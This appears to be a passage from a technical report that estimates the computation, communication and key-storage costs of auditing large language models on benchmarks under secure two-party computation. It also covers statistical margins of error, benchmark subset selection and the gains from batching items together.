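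Systems based on FSS keys are much faster, but none has a published decoding time for a LLaMA-scale model. At Sigma's rate of 4.5 seconds per pass plus 0.1 seconds per token, a decode step would take roughly 4.6 seconds and a 100-token prefill roughly 14.5 seconds. The step would therefore take about a third as long as the prefill, although it processes a hundredth of the tokens.

### Counting passes for real tests

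*Scales++* (2025) lists the sizes of MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K as they appear on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Rajore and colleagues give the size of LAMBADA, which they chose for their private test of Llama 2. The GSM8K row assumes 200 tokens per answer.

| Test | Items | What the model does | Prefills | Decode steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 5,153 | Predicts the next word | 5,153 | 0 |
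| MMLU | 14,042 | Predicts a letter | 14,042 | 0 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | Scores four endings | 40,168 | 0 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Writes a solution | 1,319 | 262,481 |

GSM8K has the fewest items but takes 51 times as many passes as LAMBADA. If its answers were as long as the draft in the *Draft-KV* example, it would need about 485,000 decode steps. A decode step takes less time than a prefill, so the running times differ by less than the number of passes. With 100-token prompts and the Sigma estimate, GSM8K would take about 16 times as long as LAMBADA.

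Pass counts also leave out the length of the prompt. Rajore and colleagues timed ten 100-token samples and used the mean as the time for every LAMBADA item. A multiple-choice question alone may be about that long, but testers often put five worked examples in front of it, which makes the prompt roughly six times as long. The number of passes stays the same, but each takes more than four times as long if Sigma's line holds that far. The time spent on attention grows faster than the line at such lengths, so the true factor is probably higher. An auditor who can do without the worked examples saves more time than most cryptographic improvements would.

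### How many items the conclusion needs

An auditor usually wants to know how the model does on a certain kind of question, and the 5,153 passages are a sample of those questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to treat language model tests this way.

Suppose the model would answer a share $p$ of all such questions correctly. Marking each item 1 or 0 gives a result with variance $p(1-p)$. The average over $n$ independent items has variance $p(1-p)/n$, and its standard error is the square root of that. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of the centre, so the margin of error is

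$$E = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, the margins and the passes they require are as follows:

| Items | Margin (points) | Passes, one per item | Passes, 200-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 | 100 | 20,000 |
| 225 | ±6.0 | 225 | 45,000 |
| 900 | ±3.0 | 900 | 180,000 |
| 3,600 | ±1.5 | 3,600 | 720,000 |
| 5,153 | ±1.3 | 5,153 | 1,030,600 |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of items and the cost of everything except the one-time setup. An auditor who can accept ±3 points instead of ±1.3 needs only 900 of LAMBADA's 5,153 items, which avoids more than four fifths of the passes. The last two columns differ by a factor of 200 at the same margin, so a question with a one-token answer is the better choice whenever it measures the same ability.

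The formula assumes that items are independent. If five items concern the same passage and the model tends to get them right or wrong together, they carry less information than five unrelated ones. With a correlation of 0.3 between items in each group of five, the variance rises by a factor of $1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$, and 900 items give only as much precision as about 410 independent ones. Running more items also usually helps more than collecting several answers to each one, because repeated answers share the same question.

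The formula is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a safety audit finds no harmful answers in 900 items, the formula gives a margin of zero. A better method is to find the failure rate $f$ at which all $n$ items would be clean only 5% of the time. Solving $(1-f)^n = 0.05$ gives $f \approx 3/n$, so 900 clean items rule out a failure rate above about 0.33% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean items, and above 0.01% about 30,000.

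Comparing groups is more expensive. An auditor might want to know whether a model does worse on questions written in one dialect than in another. Both accuracies are uncertain, and their variances add:

$$E_{\text{diff}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

With 900 items split evenly between two groups and accuracy near 70% in both, the margin on the difference in accuracy is ±6 points, twice the margin on the overall score. Reducing it to ±3 takes about 3,600 items. If one group supplies only a tenth of the items, the same margin takes about 10,000, so the auditor should balance the groups in advance. Even with a margin of ±3, the audit would miss a real gap of 3 points about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting that gap requires about 7,300 items, split equally between the groups.

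Comparing two models, such as a new version and an old one, can take fewer items because both can answer the same questions. Only the items on which they disagree contribute to the difference. If the models disagree on 10% of 900 items and have similar accuracy, the margin on the difference is about ±2.1 points. It would be ±4.2 points if each model answered a separate set of 900 items. But the parties have to run both models, which doubles the passes.

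### Can a chosen subset beat a random one?

A random sample of 100 items needs few forward passes, but its margin of error is ±9 points. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) argued in *tinyBenchmarks* that 100 carefully chosen items are enough to estimate a model's score on all of MMLU accurately. Methods of this kind use earlier models' answers to every item to find items that can represent many others. The auditor then runs the new model on only those items and estimates its full score from the results.

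These papers usually report the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the estimate and the score on the full test. If the errors follow a bell curve, this is about 0.8 standard errors, so a mean error of 2 points corresponds to a 95% margin of about ±5. This margin covers only the error from skipping part of the test. If the full test is itself a sample, that adds further uncertainty.

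A broad comparison of such methods gives little support for elaborate item selection. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at most 50 items per new model. When the new models resembled the old ones, the best of the tinyBenchmarks methods cut the error by 30% compared with averaging the new model's scores on randomly drawn items. Drawing the 50 items at random and fitting a regression to the old models' scores cut it by 37%. Repeating that random draw 10,000 times and keeping the best set increased the reduction only to 42%.

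Most methods no longer beat the plain average when they used weaker models to predict the scores of stronger ones, as an auditor of a new model would have to do. The regression had learned which items were correlated in weaker models, and that pattern didn't hold for models that got more of the hard items right.

One method did keep an advantage. It uses the old models to predict the new model's result on every item, and then uses those predictions only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. With $n$ items run out of $N$, the estimate is

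$$\text{sample average} + \frac{N-n}{N}\left(\text{mean prediction, items not run} - \text{mean prediction, items run}\right)$$

Suppose the model scores 70% on 100 items out of 1,000, and the predictions average 72% for those items and 68% for the other 900. The sample was probably a little easy, so the estimate falls to $70 - 0.9 \times 4 = 66.4\%$. If the predictions are worthless, the correction is close to zero on average. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that the gains were modest and shrank as the new model's accuracy rose above that of the old models.

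Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough*, reached a similar result on 70 benchmarks. Their own method, BestRand, stays close to random sampling. It draws a pool four times the size of the final sample, runs five existing models on the pool, and then draws 128 random subsets from it. The subset on which the five models' average scores come closest to their averages on the whole pool becomes the test. Mean errors on 44 text benchmarks, in points, were:

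| Share of items run | Random | tinyBenchmarks | BestRand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.37 | 7.45 | 6.27 |
| 10% | 3.17 | 3.26 | 2.67 |
| 20% | 2.11 | 2.26 | 1.73 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 1.45 | 0.85 |

Every method had only five earlier models to learn from, which puts tinyBenchmarks at a disadvantage. The methods that learn from old scores improve when they have more earlier models. Plain random sampling would need to run about 27% of the items to match BestRand at 20%, so BestRand saves about a quarter of the items. All the errors were larger on ten benchmarks for agents, where estimates from a random 20% of the items were off by 3.65 points on average.

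When Ling and colleagues built the subsets with older models and tested them on newer ones, the mean error was 2.27 points for tinyBenchmarks, 2.01 for plain random sampling and 1.73 for BestRand. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* makes the same objection to fixed subsets, that they rely on new models answering much as the old ones did. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) gives some evidence to the contrary, as a method that selects 10% of the items kept its lead over random sampling on held-out model families. But a stronger model is a harder test than an unfamiliar family, and an auditor will usually face a stronger model.

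Prediction is also harder with a secret test set, because few models have answered it. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) studies prediction when records of models' answers are thin, and *Scales++* avoids the need for them by choosing items from their content alone. A simpler option is for the auditor to run open-weight models on the secret questions on its own machines, without encryption and at ordinary cost. Five such models would be enough for BestRand.

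Whatever the method, an overall estimate can be accurate even when the estimates for individual skills are not. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) points out that errors can cancel when a subset has too many items on one skill and too few on another. If a model's subset score is 5 points too high in mathematics and 5 too low in reading, the average is still right. An auditor reporting on separate skills or groups therefore has to sample each separately, with enough items in each to meet the margin.

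## Preprocessing that can be reused and preprocessing that cannot

Researchers call a cost "amortised" in two different situations. Sometimes the parties do a piece of work once for a model, and every later item shares it. At other times they only do the work earlier, before the questions arrive, and each item still uses up its own portion. For an audit of $n$ items, the average cost per item is

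$$\frac{S}{n} + p + o$$

where $S$ is the one-time setup, $p$ is the preprocessing for one item and $o$ is its online work. Only $S/n$ shrinks as the audit grows. Moving work from $o$ to $p$ shortens the wait for the score but leaves the bill roughly where it was. At 7 billion parameters the difference is large. A setup of 500 GB shared by the 5,153 LAMBADA items comes to 0.1 GB each, while 255 GB of single-use keys per item stays at 255 GB however many items there are.

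### Setup that lasts for the whole audit

A homomorphic encryption key is the simplest thing to reuse. Each encryption uses fresh randomness, so encrypting the same number twice gives two unrelated ciphertexts, and the key's owner can use the same key for thousands of items.

Basic oblivious transfer relies on slow public-key operations, and a single pass through a language model needs an enormous number of transfers. The parties therefore run a small number of "base" transfers once and use fast operations to generate millions more from them. They can reuse the base transfers throughout the audit, but can use each generated transfer only once. BumbleBee's timings of individual operations exclude both base transfers and encryption-key generation, which is reasonable for an audit because thousands of items share them.

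Neither of these saves much, because neither was a large part of the total. Reusing preprocessing for the weights could save more, because the weights stay the same for every item.

### Sending the encrypted weights once

In BumbleBee, the auditor encrypts its share of the data entering a layer and sends the ciphertexts to the developer. The developer multiplies them by the weights and sends back the encrypted result. The two parties repeat this exchange for every layer and every item, although the weights never change.

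Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Nimbus*, reverse the roles. The developer encrypts the weights under its own key and sends them to the auditor before the first item. The auditor stores them on disk and can't read them. For each multiplication, the steps are then:

1. The two parties hold shares of the layer's input. Using arithmetic that wraps around at 100, say the input is 5, the auditor's share is 62 and the developer's is 43. The weight is 3.
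2. The auditor multiplies the encrypted weight by 62. The result is an encryption of 186, which counts as 86.
3. The auditor picks a random number, 20, subtracts it under encryption and sends the result to the developer.
4. The developer decrypts 66, which gives nothing away because the 20 is random. It multiplies its own share by the weight in the clear, getting 3 × 43 = 129, or 29, and adds the two to get 95.
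5. The auditor keeps 20 as its share of the output and the developer keeps 95. They add up to 115, which counts as 15, the product of 3 and 5.

Only one message crosses the network, in step 3, whereas BumbleBee needs one in each direction. This arrangement also lets Li and colleagues put each row of the weight matrix into its own ciphertext, so the results come out side by side and the auditor can pack several together with a simple shift. In BumbleBee, the useful numbers in an output ciphertext have gaps between them, and closing the gaps takes extra computation.

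On BERT-base, the matrix products ran 2.9 to 12.5 times faster than BumbleBee's. For the whole model, the paper reports 60% less communication and gives two ranges for the speedup, 2.7 to 4.7 times in the abstract and 2.7 to 5.9 times in its list of contributions. Only part of this improvement comes from reuse. Li and colleagues also replaced the activation functions and softmax with simpler approximations, which made those steps 2.9 to 4.0 times faster and lowered accuracy by 0.08% on average. An auditor could adopt either change without the other.

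Matrix products take up a larger share of the runtime in a larger model, accounting for 316 of the 478 seconds in BumbleBee's LLaMA-7B run. If the BERT-base range held for LLaMA-7B, those 316 seconds would fall to between 25 and 109, and the whole pass to between 187 and 271 seconds, without any change to the activations. That is a useful gain, but the auditor still has to repeat the multiplications for every item.

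The storage for a 7-billion-parameter model has to be estimated. Suppose each ciphertext has 8,192 slots and stores two numbers of 100 to 200 bits per slot, which is typical for this kind of encryption. Most rows in LLaMA-7B's weight matrices hold 4,096 weights and leave half the slots empty. The longer rows need two ciphertexts, or four in the output matrix. The whole model takes about 1.4 million ciphertexts, or roughly 300 to 600 GB, compared with 13 GB for the same weights in ordinary 16-bit form. (A common trick replaces half of each new ciphertext with a short random seed, which would halve the transfer.)

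An organisation that can run the protocol at all can manage a few hundred gigabytes of encrypted weights. The auditor must also read them from disk for each pass or batch, which takes 30 to 60 seconds at 10 GB per second. Each setup works for only one set of weights, so an audit that compares two versions of a model needs two setups.

The developer may object that this scheme leaves a complete encrypted copy of the weights on the auditor's disk, whereas in BumbleBee the weights never leave the developer's machines. If someone later stole the decryption key or broke the encryption, that copy would reveal the model. The auditor can agree to delete the copy after the audit, but the developer can't check that it has.

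### CipherGPT and a pool of ten million tokens

CipherGPT, another two-party system, exploits fixed weights differently. It uses vector oblivious linear evaluation, in which one party holds a single number, the other holds a long list, and they end up with shares of the product of that number and each entry. In efficient versions, the parties exchange a fairly short message and each expands it into a long list of random products. The message grows much more slowly than the list, so a longer list requires less communication per entry.

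In a language model, the single number is a weight and the list holds the values it multiplies, one for each token, so the list's length is the number of tokens that pass through the model. Since preprocessing works on random stand-ins for the real values, the parties can pool tokens from many items, including tokens the model has not generated yet. Lu and colleagues, whose system competes with CipherGPT, say communication becomes low when the list's length reaches about $10^7$.

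An audit can pool a lot of tokens, but usually fewer than that. The table uses the pass counts worked out earlier, with 100 tokens per prompt unless stated:

| Audit | Tokens pooled | Share of ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 900 one-prediction items | 90,000 | 1% |
| GSM8K, 200-token answers | 390,000 | 4% |
| LAMBADA | 520,000 | 5% |
| MMLU | 1.4 million | 14% |
| HellaSwag, four endings each | 4.0 million | 40% |
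| MMLU with five worked examples, 600 tokens | 8.4 million | 84% |

A smaller pool still gets some benefit, but if the setup message had a fixed size, its share per token would be about 19 times as large for LAMBADA as for a pool of ten million tokens. Adding worked examples to fill the pool makes no sense, because every added token requires computation in all 32 layers. Long written answers can reach the threshold, since 900 answers of 11,000 tokens each total about ten million. But at the 4.6 seconds estimated earlier for a decode step in Sigma, ten million steps would keep one pair of machines busy for nearly a year and a half. CipherGPT's matrix method is therefore probably the wrong choice for audits of a practical size.

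Pooling also differs from reuse because pooled material can be used only once. Making CipherGPT's random products in bulk takes less work per product, but each one still serves a single token. Li and colleagues' encrypted weights remain on disk after the audit and can be used for more items.

### What a second use would give away

Multiplication triples and FSS keys can be used only once because, as Ma and colleagues note, a mask used twice reveals the difference between the two values it hid. In an audit, such differences would be enough to expose both sides' private data. A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers from a table that the developer owns. If the parties used one set of keys for two questions, the developer could subtract the masked lists at each position and get the difference between two rows of its table. LLaMA has 32,000 tokens, so the developer would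 have about a billion ordered pairs to check, which a computer can do quickly. A difference of zero would show that the two questions had the same token in the same place.

The auditor could try to recover the weights in the same way. At each matrix multiplication, it would see the difference between two inputs, $d$, and the difference between the two outputs, which is $Wd$ apart from rounding. Each such pair gives a set of linear equations in the secret weights $W$. Solving for a matrix with 4,096 columns takes 4,096 independent differences. Each 128-token pass after the first supplies 128, so in principle 33 passes on one set of keys would be enough.

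By the same reasoning, reusing a mask is safe when the masked value is the same every time, because the difference between the masked versions is then always zero and reveals nothing. The weights stay the same, so the parties could mask them once, keep the masked version, and draw new masks only for the data that changes from item to item. How much this would save depends on what takes up the space in a set of keys.

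### Sigma's keys

Gupta and colleagues publish the preprocessing costs of Sigma in an appendix. These are for one pass over 128 tokens:

| Model | Key size | Time to generate | Time to deliver | Online time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 16.84 GB | 1.41 s | 14.33 s | 1.72 s |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3B | 76.19 GB | 6.20 s | 64.84 s | 7.19 s |
| Llama 2 7B | 255.41 GB | 20.13 s | 217.37 s | 23.09 s |
| Llama 2 13B | 419.01 GB | 40.57 s | 356.61 s | 37.59 s |

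The delivery times are exactly the key size divided by the link's full speed of 9.4 Gbps, so they are a best case.

The keys are large because FSS replaces messages with stored material. In Sigma's CPU version, each activation in Llama 2 requires 58 bytes of online communication but needs 1.46 KB of keys, about 25 times as much. With 45 million activations per pass, these keys alone take up about 66 GB.

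It matters whether 255 GB is the amount for one party or for both. Gupta and colleagues define key size as the storage for one key of a pair, which points to one party. Lu and colleagues seem to have read it that way too, since they chart Sigma's traffic on BERT-base at 34.4 GB, about twice 16.84. Ma and colleagues' measurements give a more direct check. They report Sigma's keys for LLaMA-7B at three shorter lengths, calling the figures "total offline material", which could mean either:

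| Input tokens | Sigma keys | FuseFSS keys |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 71.63 GB | 68.95 GB |
| 32 | 95.74 GB | 90.17 GB |
| 64 | 146.10 GB | 134.19 GB |

A curve through the three Sigma figures, with $k$ for the number of tokens, is

$$\text{key size in GB} = 48.2 + 1.44\,k + 0.0014\,k^2$$

For 128 tokens it gives 255.4 GB, which matches Gupta and colleagues' figure almost exactly. The constant appears to come from storing one 8-byte masking number per weight in each set of keys. The matrices in LLaMA-7B's 32 layers hold 6.48 billion weights, so these numbers would take up 48.2 GB, counting a gigabyte as $2^{30}$ bytes. Both parties need such a number for every weight, which would take 16 bytes per weight in total, so the published sizes are almost certainly per party.

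For 5,153 items at 255 GB each, each party needs about 1.3 petabytes of keys, or 1.4 in decimal units. The dealer has to send twice that in total. At 100 tokens per item, which is closer to the length of a LAMBADA passage, the curve gives 206 GB per item and 1.1 petabytes per party.

Das and colleagues list the same 255 GB and 419 GB in their cost table as keys per query, but their introduction describes terabytes of communication "for one-time setup". An auditor who budgeted for a one-time setup would underestimate the total by a factor equal to the number of items.

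The 48 GB of masking numbers for the weights is the part the parties could safely reuse. Sigma's published sizes include it for every pass. Reusing it would cut the data for the LAMBADA audit by about a fifth, from 1.3 petabytes per party to just under 1.1. The parties could also avoid delivering these numbers by generating them from a short shared seed, since they only need to be random.

The saving is much greater for written answers. If the curve holds down to a single token, a decode step needs about 50 GB of keys, nearly all of it for masking the weights. The 262,481 decode steps in GSM8K would then use about 13 petabytes per party. If the parties masked the weights only once, each step would need perhaps 2 GB, including attention to earlier tokens, and the total would fall to about half a petabyte. No published system runs FSS decoding on a LLaMA-scale model in this way, so this is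 an estimate of what the design would allow.

FuseFSS shows that a better protocol for non-linear functions helps little here. Its keys are 20 to 24% smaller than Sigma's on BERT and GPT models, but only 4 to 8% smaller on LLaMA-7B with prompts of up to 64 tokens. A curve fitted to its three LLaMA-7B key sizes has the same constant term of about 48 GB. Ma and colleagues shrank the keys for the functions they redesigned, but the masks for the weights stayed the same size.

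### Who could be the dealer

Lu and colleagues call a system like Sigma "(2+1)-PC", meaning two parties and a helper, the dealer. The dealer knows every mask, so it could recover both the questions and the model if it had a record of the messages between the parties.

So neither the auditor nor the developer can be the dealer. A university, a government testing body or an accounting firm could, provided it has no stake in the score. Cloud companies are technically well placed, but many invest in AI developers or sell them computing power. The dealer must also destroy its random seeds after the audit, because a leaked seed combined with an old recording of the traffic would be as damaging as collusion.

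Besides being honest, the dealer must make the keys correctly, which Gupta and colleagues' proof of semi-honest security assumes. Faulty keys would produce a wrong score, and they look as random as good ones. The parties could open a few randomly chosen key sets, check them together and discard them, which would require making some extra sets.

A secure enclave could act as the dealer, but an auditor and a developer who both trust an enclave that far might prefer to run the whole test inside it, as Trask and colleagues did. The argument for using it only as a dealer is that it never holds the weights, so an attacker who broke into it would gain nothing without a recording of the protocol.

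The dealer needs much longer to deliver the keys than to generate them. One machine with a GPU would take 29 hours to generate keys for 5,153 items on Llama 2 7B, slightly less than the 33 hours of online computation. Ma and colleagues' newer cards generate a 64-token key set in 6.4 seconds. Delivering the keys for all the items would take 13 days per party over a 9.4 Gbps link. To keep pace with the online phase, the dealer would need a connection of about 90 Gbps to each party, and the price of moving that much data is a separate problem.

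### Making the keys without a dealer

Gupta and colleagues name two alternatives to a dealer, general-purpose two-party computation and protocols specialised for making keys, but they use neither.

An FSS key for a comparison is built from a tree of random numbers, each level of which is generated using the standard cipher AES. By the formula in the Sigma paper, a key pair for comparing 35-bit numbers, about the size needed for Llama 2's activations, takes 112 AES encryptions, so 45 million activations take about 5 billion. A dealer can do these encryptions quickly because it knows the masks. Without a dealer, neither party may know the masks, so the two must carry out each encryption as a secure computation.

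A standard AES circuit has about 6,400 AND gates. In a garbled circuit, a classic method of two-party computation, each AND gate requires 32 bytes of traffic. The activation keys for one pass would need about a petabyte of traffic, nearly as much as the dealer sends one party for all 5,153 items. Newer methods based on oblivious transfer need a few bits per gate, which reduces the traffic to around 16 TB per pass. BumbleBee would send roughly 100 GB for a prompt of the same length if its traffic grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

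Gupta and colleagues cite a specialised protocol by Doerner and Shelat that keeps the encryptions outside the secure computation but requires each party to expand the whole tree. For a 35-bit comparison, the tree has about 268 million leaves, and one pass would need 45 million trees. The method suits small tables far better than comparisons of this size.

An auditor who can't find a dealer should therefore choose BumbleBee, which is built for two parties, and accept its slower computation instead of trying to run Sigma without a dealer.

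### Storing the keys, and running out

Gupta and colleagues' test machines each had 1 TB of memory, enough to hold the keys for three passes of Llama 2 7B. Any further keys must be stored on disk or received over the network. Even keys already in memory slow the computation, because the machine must copy them to the graphics processor. For BERT-large, this copying took half of Sigma's online time.

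Huang and colleagues examined how storing the keys on disk affects inference speed. For BERT-base on a 1 GB-per-second wide-area link, a disk that reads 1 GB per second made a single inference 47% slower. With batches of 128, the same disk cut online throughput to 12% of its normal level. A set of drives reading about 10 GB per second removed nearly all of the delay. Llama 2 7B would need about 12 GB per second to load each set of keys in the 23 seconds that a pass takes.

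In a simulated shortage, two parties ran 200 jobs on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with a new job arriving every 10 seconds on average. Each job was a batch of 128 images, and together the jobs needed about 3.8 TB of keys. When the parties had too few keys stored locally, they had to stop and wait for the dealer, and jobs queued for more than 300 seconds. On the same slow network, throughput fell from about 6 images per second to 0.4 once the stored keys ran out.

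An auditor, unlike the operator of a commercial service, knows in advance how many items there will be. The parties can therefore calculate how much key material they need, but they still have to store it. Suppose each party starts the LAMBADA audit with 100 TB of keys and receives more at 9.4 Gbps. The stock runs out in less than three hours, and from then on the keys for each item take 217 seconds to arrive. The audit takes 12 days instead of the 13 it would take with no initial stock. To finish in the 33 hours that the online phase takes, each party would need nearly 90% of its keys, about 1.2 petabytes, on disk before the first item.

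## What running many items together saves

The estimate of 33 online hours for LAMBADA assumes that the parties finish each item before starting the next. Items run in a batch would share their rounds, but most of the preprocessing would remain because each item still uses up its own keys.

### One wait for the whole batch

The time for a batch of $b$ items is roughly

$$T(b) = r\,\delta + b\left(\frac{v}{w} + c\right)$$

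where $r$ is the number of rounds, $\delta$ the network delay in each round, $v$ the number of bytes sent per item, $w$ the bandwidth and $c$ the computing time per item. The waiting, $r\delta$, is the only part that doesn't grow with $b$. As the batch grows, the time per item falls towards $v/w + c$ and no further, so the largest possible gain over running items singly is

$$1 + \frac{r\,\delta}{v/w + c}$$

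The hypothetical audit from the first section had 500 rounds, 10 GB of traffic and 10 seconds of computing per item, on a link that carries 1 GB per second. Between two cities, each item takes 35 seconds of waiting and 20 seconds of computing and data transfer. Batches of ten cut the time per item from 55 seconds to 23.5, and the whole audit from 15.3 hours to 6.5. Batches of a hundred cut the audit to 5.7 hours, and no batch size can bring it below 5.6. With both parties in the same building, the waiting is only a hundredth of a second per item, so batching saves almost nothing.

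### Testing the model on BERT-Base

Huang and colleagues ran BERT-Base on 128-token inputs under ordinary two-party secret sharing, using an optimised version of the CrypTen library, and under two-party FSS, using Sigma. They measured computing time on machines with one A6000 graphics processor each. They ran both parties on a single machine and calculated the network time from the number of rounds and the size of the messages, rather than measuring it over real long-distance links. Their network times therefore fit the batch-time model by design, so their results can test only whether the computing time per item stays constant.

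The gain from batching is the published time for a single item multiplied by the published throughput at a batch size of 128. These figures are rounded, so the smaller gains are approximate.

| Network | Delay | Bandwidth | Secret sharing, with preprocessing | FSS, online only | FSS, with preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast wide-area | 70 ms | 50 GB/s | 51× | 25× | 6.4× |
| Medium wide-area | 70 ms | 1 GB/s | 26× | 15× | 2.3× |
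| Slow wide-area | 70 ms | 0.07 GB/s | 4× | 3× | about 1× |
| Fast local | 0.02 ms | 50 GB/s | 2.4× | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| Ordinary local | 0.02 ms | 1 GB/s | 1.5× | 1.2× | about 1× |

The 51-fold gain requires both a long delay and very high bandwidth. Few auditors will have a link that carries 50 GB per second, which is about the fastest dedicated connection that Amazon sells. At 1 GB per second the gain halves, and on the slow link sending the data takes far longer than waiting out the delays.

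Running many items together saves more time with secret sharing than with FSS, because the items share the time spent waiting on the network and secret sharing involves more waiting. The two fast networks differ only in delay, so comparing running times on them gives about 2,500 rounds per pass for secret sharing and 450 for FSS.

Computing time per item falls when items are run together. On the fast local network, it fell from 5.2 seconds for a single item to about 2 in a batch, probably because one item is too little work to keep a graphics processor busy. The times fit a fixed 3 seconds of computing per pass plus 2 seconds per item. With $c$ fixed at its single-item value, the model predicts a gain of only 28 for secret sharing on the fast wide-area link. With the corrected times, it gives 0.29 items per second on that link, the rate Huang and colleagues report. For FSS, the same method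 gives 0.76 against a reported 0.75.

Batching barely reduces FSS preprocessing time. On the fast wide-area link, preprocessing takes about 5 seconds for a single item and 4.5 seconds per item in a batch.

Batching can change which protocol an auditor should choose. On the medium link, with preprocessing counted, a single item takes 55 seconds with FSS and 187 with secret sharing. In batches of 128, FSS takes about 24 seconds per item and secret sharing about 7. FSS remains faster only if the keys are already in place, in which case it processes 0.44 items per second, compared with 0.15 for secret sharing.

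Batching also makes it practical for the parties to be in different cities. With secret sharing and 50 GB per second, moving from the local network to the wide-area one makes a single BERT-Base item 35 times slower, but a batch of 128 only 1.7 times slower. Huang and colleagues consider wide-area links the realistic case, because it is harder to treat two parties as independent when their machines are in the same provider's building.

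### What changes at 7 billion parameters

The gains for BERT-Base won't carry over in full to Llama 2 7B. Waiting grows with the number of layers, which rises from 12 to 32, but the work grows much faster, so waiting takes up a smaller share of the total. Gupta and colleagues' online time for Llama 2 7B is 13 times their time for BERT-Base.

The number of rounds for the larger model has to be estimated from smaller ones. The BERT-Base figures imply about 38 rounds per layer for Sigma, and Gupta and colleagues' wide-area test of BERT-tiny implies closer to 60. With 32 layers and a 70-millisecond delay per round, the waiting adds up to between 85 and 130 seconds. Computing and sending data for a 128-token pass takes another 23 seconds at 9.4 Gbps. Batching could therefore make the online phase at most five to seven times faster, compared with about 17 times for BERT-Base at a similar bandwidth.

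The parties would probably run out of memory well before that point. If they treat the batch as one large matrix, they need only one set of masks for the weights, which accounts for 48 GB of the 255 GB of keys that each party uses for an item. The other 207 GB is separate for every item. A machine with 1 TB of memory can hold the keys for a batch of four, which would run 2.4 to 2.8 times faster per item than single items on the 70-millisecond link. A batch of 128 would need about 27 TB per party.

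Larger batches are possible if the parties read the keys from disk layer by layer, but the disks must then supply keys as fast as the computation uses them. The BERT-Base results already depend on this. Huang and colleagues assume that all keys are in memory before timing starts, but by Gupta and colleagues' key sizes, a batch of 128 would need about 2.2 TB, and the test machines had 512 GB. Ordinary secret sharing needs much less memory, with a peak of under 1 GB of main memory and 4 GB on the graphics processor for BERT-Base.

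Batching helps decode steps more, even on a local network. By the line fitted earlier to Sigma's times on newer graphics processors, a pass takes 4.5 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per token, so a step that processes one token spends nearly all its time on the fixed 4.5 seconds. If the parties ran the next step of 64 different answers together, the pass would take about 11 seconds, or 0.17 seconds per answer instead of 4.6. The decode steps in GSM8K would then take about 13 hours instead of two weeks. The keys would also shrink, from about 3.2 TB per party for 64 separate steps to perhaps under 200 GB for one shared pass.

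These decoding figures are optimistic because they exclude the time each answer spends on attention to its own earlier tokens and the gaps left in the batch when shorter answers finish first. No published FSS system has decoded text this way at LLaMA scale. Still, the possible saving is so large that an auditor who needs written answers should look for a system that can batch decode steps before one with a faster single pass.

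### Filling a ciphertext with many items

Batching saves almost no waiting time in systems that use homomorphic encryption throughout, but it can let them process more items with the same operations. CKKS, the encryption scheme these systems use, typically packs 32,768 numbers into the slots of one ciphertext. Each operation acts on every slot at once, so it takes the same time whether 128 slots are in use or all of them.

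*MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that depends on packing many items into each ciphertext. Each ciphertext holds one column of the model's internal data for every item. For a 128-token input, a column is 128 numbers, so a ciphertext has room for 256 items. The order of the values also matters. Suppose item A has the values 1, 2, 3 and item B has 4, 5, 6, and the server needs to shift each item's values by one place. If the items sit side by side as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, moving every slot by one mixes them, and repairing this takes another slow operation. If they alternate as 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, moving every slot by two gives 2, 5, 3, 6, 1, 4, which shifts each item's values by one place without mixing the items.

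On BERT-base, MOAI takes 2.36 minutes per item on one H200 graphics processor, averaged over a batch of 256 items, so the batch takes about ten hours. A batch of ten items would take almost as long, because the operations are the same even when most of the slots are empty. An audit of 900 items would take four batches, or about 40 hours on one processor.

The best-known batched result for a larger model is in *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Its system, NEXUS, runs Llama-3-8B on four A100 graphics processors and produces one word from an eight-token prompt in 51.84 seconds per item, averaged over a batch of 32. Das and colleagues multiply this by 32 to get the time for a query on its own, about 28 minutes.

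Nobody timed that single query, and 28 minutes is probably too high. Bootstrapping, the operation that refreshes a ciphertext, takes about 21 of the 52 seconds. An eight-token prompt in Llama-3-8B has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 internal values, exactly enough to fill one ciphertext, so different items can't share a refresh. The published times are consistent with this, since they work out to 0.16 seconds per refresh both for BERT-base, where an item fills three ciphertexts, and for Llama-3-8B, where it fills one. Batching could still reduce the time for matrix products, and it can keep all four processors busy.

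Huang and colleagues ran NEXUS on BERT-Base without batching and estimated 149 seconds per item on one graphics processor, extrapolating for the layers that did not fit in its memory. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report 37.3 seconds per item in batches on four processors, which is also about 149 seconds of processor time. The two groups used different processors, so the match may be partly luck, but there is no sign here of a 30-fold penalty for running one item alone.

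The 52 seconds may be too low. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that NEXUS's total adds up separate timings for each operation. The operations arrange data differently, and the total leaves out the time needed to convert between these arrangements. Both figures are therefore a weak basis for a budget.

*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that doesn't need batching. Running Llama-2-7B on a cluster of eight RTX 4090 graphics processors, it takes 85 seconds to process a prompt of up to 4,096 tokens, then 33 seconds to generate each output token. An earlier system the paper cites took 295 seconds to process 128 tokens with Llama-3-8B on eight H100 processors, which cost far more than RTX 4090s.

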